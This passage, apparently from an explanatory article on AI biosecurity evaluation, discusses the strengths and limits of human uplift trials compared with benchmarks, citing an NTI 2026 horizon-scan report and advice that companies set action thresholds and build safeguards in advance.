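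Righetti also warns against treating trials as conclusive. They may understate real-world effects if users later become more skilled or get better tools. Ho and Berg add that determined people could spend much longer on the work than a trial lasts. A trial can also overstate the risk if its tasks are too easy or it provides a laboratory that people would otherwise struggle to obtain. So a trial that finds no clear benefit raises some of the same doubts as a low benchmark score, though it tests much more of what has to go right.

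*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a report by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls uplift studies substantially more informative than typical benchmarks. It also reports experts' concern that evaluators have produced many measurements without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable. If a trial found that models raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, a company couldn't decide from that figure alone whether to restrict its model. Righetti advises companies to decide in advance which results would require action, and to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building and testing them can take months.
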